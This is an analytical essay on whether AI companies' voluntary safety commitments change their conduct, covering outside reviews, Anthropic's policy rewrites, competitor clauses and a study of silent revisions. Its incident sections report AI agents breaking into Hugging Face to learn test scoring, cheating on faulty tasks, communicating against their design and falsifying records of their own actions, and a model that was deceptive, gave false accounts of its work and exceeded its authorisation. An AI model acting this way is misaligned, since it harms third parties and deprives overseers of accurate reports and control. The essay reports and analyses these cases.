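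However, the public needs to be able to trust the verdict, and the terms of METR's 2026 pilot with four companies left room for doubt. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the pilot before approving the use of its private information, and nobody would announce that it had taken part. Companies could also have private details removed, and METR explicitly noted the removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

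If companies can withdraw from a review silently, the public record can be distorted even when everything published is accurate. Suppose METR begins eight reviews and finds a serious problem in two. If one of those two companies withdraws, the public sees seven reviews and one serious problem, so the rate appears to be one in seven when it is actually one in four.

METR says that it depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and some of its judgments. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also discloses that the companies it has worked with have supplied model access and computing credit for its research. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of this means they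 are wrong, but a reviewer that needs a company's goodwill to do its next review has a reason to be lenient in the current one.

Better contracts can remove some of these weaknesses. When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the reviewer. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. By contrast, none of the twelve frameworks SaferAI assessed, including Anthropic's earlier policy, promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

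An independent reviewer with an unredacted report is still reading the company's own account. If staff left something out, the reviewer may not know to ask about it. An investigation can go further. METR, which had looked into the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, later agreed to investigate the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic agrees, whereas a company could not end a legally required audit by declining to renew it.

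## What the promises have changed in companies' conduct

Even when outsiders can confirm that a company did what it promised, they can't easily tell whether it acted because of the promise. A company whose chatbot helped a terrorist would lose customers and face lawsuits, whether or not it had signed a commitment.

Suppose that a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year. If it saves the company $12 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the company will adopt it without any promise. If it saves only $7 million, a promise can tip the decision, provided that breaking it would cost the company more than the missing $3 million, perhaps through bad publicity. In general, a promise changes what a company does only when:

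V < K < V + L

Here V is what the safeguard is worth to the company, K is what it costs, and L is what the company expects to lose by breaking its promise. With V = 7 and L = 5, the promise gets the company to adopt a safeguard that costs 10 but not one that costs 30. If outsiders would notice a breach only half the time, L falls to 2.5, and the company no longer adopts even the safeguard that costs 10.

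Outsiders can't learn much about what the promises changed by comparing companies that made them with companies that didn't, because a company that already intends to be careful is more likely to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest for keeping the White House commitments, but they might have done most of the same things without signing. Individual cases are more useful, especially when a safeguard was expensive and the company had few other reasons to adopt it.

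### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic provides the best evidence that a promise led to new safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) writes that it developed better classifiers to comply. These are separate systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls "reasonable costs", though it gives no figure.

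The policy probably mattered because the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company with no written threshold could easily have used this uncertainty as a reason to wait. Anthropic also says that, by requiring the safeguards before a model could launch, the policy showed its growing staff how important they were and sped up the work.

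However, this is Anthropic's own account, and it appeared in the announcement of a new policy that dropped the company's promise to pause. Anthropic therefore had some reason to present the old policy as a success. It also admitted failures. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and it says this mostly did not happen.

Anthropic had commercial reasons for the safeguards too. Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so refusing such requests loses little revenue, while a single attack could ruin the company. It would probably have built a filter even without the policy, though it might have been weaker or come later. Even with the promise in place, Anthropic later left the filters off for eleven months in its contractors' chats.

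### How frameworks spread between companies

Anthropic also credits its policy with influencing its rivals. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies have since added classifiers much like its own to guard against biological weapons. The dates fit this account, as OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

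Governments were also pressing companies to publish frameworks, though. Google DeepMind's came out days before the Seoul summit, where Google and 15 other companies promised to publish one. Most of the later frameworks came from companies that had made the same promise. Anthropic may have supplied the design, while the summit gave other companies a reason to adopt it and a deadline.

A company can copy another's safety policy more easily than its safeguards. OpenAI first used its "High" safeguards for biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it had no definite evidence that its model had crossed the threshold, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution. The two companies had written separate policies and then made the same cautious choice, which suggests that the policies affected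 their decisions.

But both companies faced the same danger at about the same time. By July, OpenAI would also have looked careless if it had launched a comparable model with weaker protections than Anthropic's. If OpenAI acted for that second reason, it was responding to Anthropic's conduct more than to its own promise. This would support Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top", at least for a safeguard that loses the company few sales.

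### Promises kept late or barely

Companies have often done less than they promised, even when the promise would have been easy to keep. A year after the White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that companies were keeping them unevenly. Companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, but OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, and the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions. The commitments also named testing whether a model could copy itself, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

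Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most of them were technically meeting most of the commitments. The wording was so vague that even a reward programme with large gaps arguably complied. Companies could also keep their promise to test a model while giving testers very little time. OpenAI reportedly fitted its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024, and a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

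It is easier to tell whether a company has published a safety document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later, explaining that the March release had been experimental. In April OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 with no safety report. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI was comparing it with the best models of 2025, but the White House commitments apply to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, and GPT-4.1 almost certainly meets that standard.

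Elon Musk's xAI missed its own deadline for revising its safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. The revised version appeared in August, a month after xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

A safety report costs very little compared with training a model, so these companies must have expected to lose even less by publishing late. They may still have run the tests on time. But customers used some models for weeks before outsiders could read the results, and other models never got a report. The promises did have some effect, because critics could cite them, and Google and xAI eventually published the missing documents.

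### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI let three people from AI safety organisations investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research.

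METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. They joined the attack even though they recognised it went beyond their assigned tasks. Agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

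The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how the test was scored. Early reports, including one by The Decoder, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

At the time, OpenAI had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and had its own Preparedness Framework. It is hard to show that it broke any of these promises. The White House commitments called for testing, and the agents were being tested. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, but OpenAI had not yet put any model in that category. Axios reports that Astra, the first model OpenAI later put there, was not involved in the break-in.

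Models that OpenAI had not rated Critical broke into another company without a person directing them. One possible reason they were not rated Critical is that the threshold describes what a single model can do, while METR found that the agents together did things none could have done alone.

OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused on staff use of its models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all tool-use training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

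OpenAI's promises did not oblige it to let anyone investigate, but METR had been urging companies to let independent researchers examine their most serious incidents. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI twice invited the team back when it had questions or needed more data. But the inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the need to keep developers willing to cooperate affected some of its judgments, as it had in its pilot with four companies.

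Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to MacRumors (2026). In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. All three companies had safety frameworks but found out about this danger only after it had affected someone else.

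### Restricted and cancelled releases

Companies have also held back models they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. According to MacRumors, the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them. Anthropic released a safer model of the same class to the public in June, so it gave up about two months of general sales.

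Anthropic's policy does not explain its decision to restrict Mythos Preview very well. The policy's conditions for delaying development concern models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or greatly speed up AI progress, not models that are good at hacking. Companies also restricted releases before they had such policies. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse. Even without a promise, Anthropic had good reasons to restrict Mythos Preview, because its customers' software was at risk and it would have been blamed for an attack. The restriction also advertised how powerful the model was.

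OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. It first limited the model to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The public version also refuses to write working attacks on software flaws, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports, although some security firms would pay for that ability.

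By then OpenAI had already slowed or stopped parts of its work several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| July, just after the break-in | Stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Announced that it had suspended staff access to a long-running model and later restored some of it | The model had failed in ways that existing tests did not catch |
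| 7 August | Tightened its controls on Astra and slowed the model's development | Tests could not rule out the Critical level |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused a stage of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run | Both the break-in and the Astra results |
| 25 September | Announced another training pause | Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites |
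| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October | The model had failed OpenAI's own safety standards |

Some of these steps were expensive. In its August statement, OpenAI says that stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of monitored runs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

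OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a finished product. The model would have powered ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

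*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the decision a delay, but OpenAI said it would instead put the work into making its next models safer. By late November, OpenAI was rolling out a GPT-6.2 model, so customers did not wait long for a successor.

### What prompted the restraint

The controls on Astra come closest to what a promise is meant to achieve. They followed from the Critical threshold OpenAI had written in advance and included monitoring whenever the model used tools. A significant amount of work on Astra stayed paused until staff could move it into more secure systems. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, so there is no sign that officials ordered the delay.

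Even so, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after slowing it down. Transformer argues that researchers could not understand Astra or confidently control it. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and said it had added costly monitoring to the released product. The framework probably made the release slower and safer, but it left OpenAI to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable.

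The framework is harder to credit for the August training pause. OpenAI named two causes, one of them a highly public attack on another company. It also had a commercial motive, since both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public and a second break-in could have frightened investors.

Anthropic's behaviour in the same month also suggests that frameworks leave a lot of room for judgment. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By early September it had paused some training. Fortune (2026) links the pause to a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's models had taken unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's policy had not changed in those weeks, but a government body had produced new evidence about its models.

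Public and political pressure probably played a larger part in September. Lawmakers, experts and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so the companies knew that it could intervene.

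OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the story, so it is less likely that OpenAI planned the announcement for the meeting. The Associated Press attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

The model's reported faults were dishonesty and exceeding its instructions. OpenAI did not say that the model had crossed a Preparedness Framework threshold, and in August the company had already said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The framework may still have helped indirectly, since a company used to testing models before release has staff who look for such faults and managers who expect to hear about them. But Jain's statement did not specify the standard GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2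 to the same one.

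## How the promises are rewritten over time

A company that finds a safety promise too expensive can publish a new version of its policy without the promise, and critics then have no breach to point to.

Take again the safeguard that costs a company $10 million a year and is worth $7 million to it. If breaking the promise would cost another $5 million, the company keeps the safeguard. But suppose it could drop the promise from its policy and lose only $2 million in goodwill. Keeping the safeguard costs it a net $3 million, so it would rewrite the policy instead. If R is the cost of rewriting, a promise changes what a company does only when:

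V < K < V + min(L, R)

V is again the safeguard's value to the company, K is its cost, and L is the loss from breaking the promise. R is the loss from changing the promise, and min(L, R) is the smaller of the two losses. R is low when readers accept the company's reasons for a change, and lower still when they don't notice the change.

### How Anthropic's pause promise changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public history of any safety framework. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes the original promise, in which Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more powerful models before it could follow the procedures for their level.

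The October 2024 version was softer. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance but were faster or simpler.

Anthropic retained a narrower promise to pause training. It would monitor models during training and, if one became as capable as a model that needed ASL-3 security, stop training it until that security was in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

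The February 2026 rewrite removed the remaining unilateral pause, along with a promise to delete a model's weights as a last resort.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause or delay when safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows temporary measures instead; lengthens the interval between full assessments from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
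| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the unilateral pause; adds competitor clauses, public goals and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may pause in other cases; rewords the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
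| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Rewords the automated research threshold again; lets Anthropic restrict who sees the complete Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

In the same month that it first used ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to protect against insiders able to steal a model. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters, and that these few employees added little to it. That may be right, but Anthropic lowered the standard just as it was about to apply.

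Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, with a row for each dangerous capability.

For AI that helps people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's commitment nearly matches its recommendation. The company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and it expects to meet the recommendation.

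Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ much more for AI that can automate research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no users, even those backed by a leading state, and no malicious insiders could cause a catastrophe with the model, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development activity, assess its models' alignment, improve its internal red-teaming and publish the findings. It could do all of this and still be unable to show that the model was safe.

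GovAI notes that Anthropic had presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments under the old policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives three reasons for the rewrite. The capability thresholds were less clear than Anthropic had expected, regulation was moving slowly, and the highest safety levels would be almost impossible for a company to reach alone.

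Unclear thresholds are a problem for an automatic pause. If tests can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, a company may stop for months unnecessarily, or justify continuing despite a real danger. But this is a better reason to improve the tests, or to pause when they are inconclusive, than to remove the pause.

Slow regulation worsens the collective action problem. Anthropic could have accepted a temporary disadvantage if it had expected a law to bind its rivals soon, but the disadvantage of acting alone grows with every year without one.

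The third reason leads to the best defence of the rewrite, which is that a promise nobody can keep distorts a company's planning. Suppose a security team can do 100 units of work before the next model is ready. Protecting the model from ordinary criminals takes 80 units, while protecting it from a leading state's hackers takes 500. A company that has promised to stop the state hackers may spend all 100 units on that, fail, and leave the model exposed to ordinary criminals too. Or it may quietly redefine the standard until it can claim to have met it. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

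There is some evidence that achievable goals work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method that matches all the outsiders in its reward programme combined at finding ways around its weapons filters. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and finished in early October 2026. However, it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it judged the result itself.

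The defence is weaker when applied to the pause. The old policy required Anthropic to achieve the security or stop, so it could always comply by stopping, even if the security was impossible. Anthropic seemed unable to keep the promise while staying at the front of the race, but the promise existed for exactly that situation.

### The competitor clauses, case by case

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the competitor clauses that replaced the pause. In the table, "highly capable" describes a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

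| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
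| A competitor has such a model and has not contained the risk | No promised delay |
| The evidence about competitors is unclear | Use its best judgment |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's duty to match its careful competitors does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Suppose four rivals have highly capable models, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk. The chance that all four can show it is 41% (0.8^4), so the duty would probably not apply even in a fairly responsible industry.

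A rival's secrecy about its safeguards has the same effect here as carelessness. Even if the safeguards are excellent, Anthropic may not have the strong evidence that the clause requires. Proprietary safety research therefore makes other companies' promises weaker as well as harder to check.

Both promises to delay also apply only when there is good evidence. If Anthropic is unsure whether it leads, or whether its rivals are safe, neither promise requires it to delay.

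The automated research threshold has moved too. In February 2026, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, either a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or automation had to double the pace of AI progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. If a normal year makes AI training nine times more effective, a year at double the rate would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9). In the July version, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

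### What happened when the threshold arrived

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

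Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had already done so by 15 July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Anthropic kept some material out of METR's public assessment, including its forecasts for future models, so readers can't check the November decision.

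This timing supports the objection that a promise was never a constraint if the company abandons it just as it begins to bind. Anthropic said in its February announcement that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The old policy had treated a dramatic speed-up in AI development as a threshold with its own required safeguards. Anthropic therefore removed its promise to stop a few months before it might have had to keep it.

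Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change course, as the blogger thezvi concedes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish Risk Reports whatever its rivals do, so thezvi's conclusion that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent" goes too far. But Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and those goals are most of what it offers at the automated research threshold.

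The objection is also too strong for the earlier years. The old policy probably helped produce better safeguards in 2025, when they were affordable, and thezvi agrees that softly binding commitments did a lot of good while Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious step. Under the formula, the promise constrained Anthropic until keeping it became harder than rewriting it.

In November, Anthropic delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei presented these actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposed. In its filing, Anthropic had said only that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

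Defenders of the rewrite can argue that Anthropic paused without a promise, as it had said it might. But the pause may have cost the company little, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares jumped on the news. Under the old promise, the pause would also have lasted until the safeguards were ready, whereas Anthropic now decides for itself when it has waited long enough. Amodei writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

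### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Zhu, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself for that kind of risk.

The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has done this and judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

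Under these conditions, a silent change would break the policy, and OpenAI could not use one reckless company as an excuse to become equally reckless. But if OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%, OpenAI could lower its own to 70% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this. In the earlier example of five companies, if the company with a 0.2% risk went back to its rivals' 2%, the total risk would rise from 7.9% to 9.6%, and OpenAI would decide whether an increase of that size was meaningful.

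The two companies' clauses also differ in what happens when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it can weaken a safeguard, so its safeguards should stay in place. Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals before it has to delay, so it can continue. However, OpenAI's clause lets it weaken safeguards it already uses, while Anthropic's basic weapons protections don't depend on what competitors do.

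Google DeepMind has made a similar change. When the company decides whether to deploy a model, version 3.0 of its framework lets it consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues took a harsher view of OpenAI's whole framework in their 2025 study, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined what the text demands, encourages, allows and refuses, and found that it calls for testing of only a small minority of the risks in a large catalogue kept at MIT. They also argued that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

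The complaint about coverage is less serious than the one about discretion, because OpenAI wrote the framework for extreme risks and handles many others elsewhere. If a company's leaders can approve exceptions to its policy, the policy can't guarantee a safeguard they oppose. But a study of the wording can't show how they will use that discretion, and OpenAI did slow its model Astra under this framework in August 2026.

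### How many changes companies fail to mention

Most changes to safety frameworks get far less attention than Anthropic's pause. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Only seven developers had at least two labelled versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

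For each pair, the method works as follows:

1. List every commitment in the old version, from "must" down to "may", and find its counterpart in the new one.
2. Record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it, and note any new commitments.
3. Count a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firm it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.
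4. Check whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of the change.

A change is "announced" if a reader of the company's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the explanation mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is "silent". The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that are silent. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not.

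For example, when Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0, it announced 28 of 86 material changes, partially announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate counts both the partially announced and the unmentioned changes, giving (31 + 27) / 86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only the unmentioned changes, giving 27 / 86, or 31%.

Anthropic explained at length why it had removed the pause, so that change counts as announced. It did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It announced the schedule for its new Risk Reports but did not say that the reports replaced a rule requiring a full assessment whenever a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold.

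| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Share of changed old commitments that got weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
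| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No explanation published | No explanation published | 65% |

For the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the explanations left out 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. Long explanations, such as Anthropic's account of version 3.0 at more than 14,000 words, did little to reduce these omissions.

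A redline, which marks every difference between two texts, works much better. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest. The redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, two of which would otherwise have been silent on the strict reading. But it did not indicate whether those two changes made the policy stronger or weaker.

Companies sometimes change the text without changing the version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta had narrowed its framework from models that matched or exceeded the best existing ones to only those that exceeded them.

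### Whether the frameworks are getting weaker

Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. OpenAI, for instance, had promised to continue enabling external research and government access to its models. The new version left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and the company's list of twelve changes did not mention this. Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened", but its threshold for AI research no longer gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example and requires only that progress accelerate substantially from "historical rates".

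The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added, though. If these are included, strengthened and new commitments slightly outnumber weakened ones. Companies have mostly loosened their old promises while adding new ones, but counting the changes can't show whether a framework has become safer overall, because a promise to pause matters much more than a promise to publish another report.

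Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not conclude that companies are hiding anything, since the staff who write the explanations may be keener to describe new measures. Either way, readers hear about a larger share of the strengthenings than of the weakenings, which makes it easier for companies to rewrite a promise.

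The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, at 33% against 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening somewhere, but more likely to leave readers to work out that it was a weakening. The statistical test behind the 70% and 52% figures also treats each change as independent, although many come from the same revision and the same authors.

The main limitation is that language models did most of the coding and no human checked it independently of Zhu. A Claude model made the first pass, then Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Later checks used more Claude models, even though the documents being assessed included a policy from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Agreement was good on whether a commitment had changed but much lower on whether the company had announced the change, where two of the models scored below the usual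 minimum for even tentative conclusions.

That disagreement affects some results more than others. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The share of weakenings barely changed. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most changes to old commitments weakened them, and that companies did not clearly announce most changes. The share they failed to mention at all is much less certain. Zhu has no figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

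### When flexibility is worth having

Weakening a commitment can sometimes improve it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required full assessments every three months, and the company found that this led staff to run tests often instead of improving them. The policy also specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, a figure that new research could quickly make obsolete. Loosening either rule would count as a weakening under Zhu's method. A law that had fixed both rules in 2023 might have kept all developers testing badly until the legislature amended it.

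It can also be hard to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a promise. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The new wording lowers the severity to about that of COVID-19 but sets a higher bar for the model, which must be able to replace the scarce experts needed to make such a weapon.

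Some revisions strengthen the promises. Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in its latest update, and Anthropic has given its Trust new powers over outside reviews.

Fast-moving science is a good reason to change how a company tests its models, and often a good reason to change where it sets a threshold. It is a much weaker reason to change what the company must do after a bad result. Of the roughly 480 material changes Zhu found, 134 fall into the first two categories and 60 into the third. As an example of the third, Meta's old framework barred the release of a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, while the new one allows release if safeguards bring the risk down. Better safeguards might justify that change. But no discovery about AI explains why Anthropic's duty to pause should depend on its competitors, and Anthropic does not claim that one does.

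A company could make its important promises harder to drop while keeping most of the useful flexibility. It could let its scientists update the tests freely but require outside approval and several months' notice before weakening the consequences of failing them. Zhu proposes that companies also list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments, which is more than California or the European Union now requires.

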